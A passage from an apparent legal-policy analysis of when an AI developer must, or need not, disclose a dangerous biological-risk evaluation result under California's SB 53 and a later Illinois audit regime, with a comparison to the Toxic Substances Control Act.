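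Saying nothing would probably be unlawful in California, because the company has to summarise the assessment and its results. A system card that gave only the figures with safeguards on could also be materially misleading. A statement that the model crossed the company's danger threshold without safeguards would probably be enough. A vaguer statement might also be enough, because the law requires the results of *assessments*, and one assessment may combine a dozen tests. For example, the company could write that it had assessed biological risk with and without safeguards and judged the remaining risk to be low. A court would have to decide whether this summary was fair or misleading, and the company would argue that it had acted reasonably and in good faith.

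From 2028, an Illinois auditor could compare that sentence with the full records. The auditor's report might be the first outside document to mention the alarming result, unless the company redacted the passage, citing public safety.

The result could still lawfully stay unpublished in several situations:

- *The company never releases the model.* California's emergency office would receive a confidential summary if the assessment concerned internal use, but the public would receive nothing.
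- *The launch is months away.* No American law makes the company warn anyone in the meantime, even if it suspects that a rival's model already on sale has the same ability.
- *The test was not part of the framework.* The company need not summarise an exploratory pilot in California, provided that its other statements about biological risk are not misleading without it.
- *The company is small.* A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less has to publish only basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses. The ban on misleading statements applies to it, but SB 53's civil penalty does not.

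If a non-profit had run the test under contract, the developer's duties would be much the same, but the non-profit would have no statutory duty to publish the results and might have no right to. Its researchers could tell the California Attorney General that the system card was misleading, but they would have no violation to report if the model was still unreleased and the company had published nothing about it. If the product had been a toxic chemical, Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act would have required the company to notify the government within weeks.
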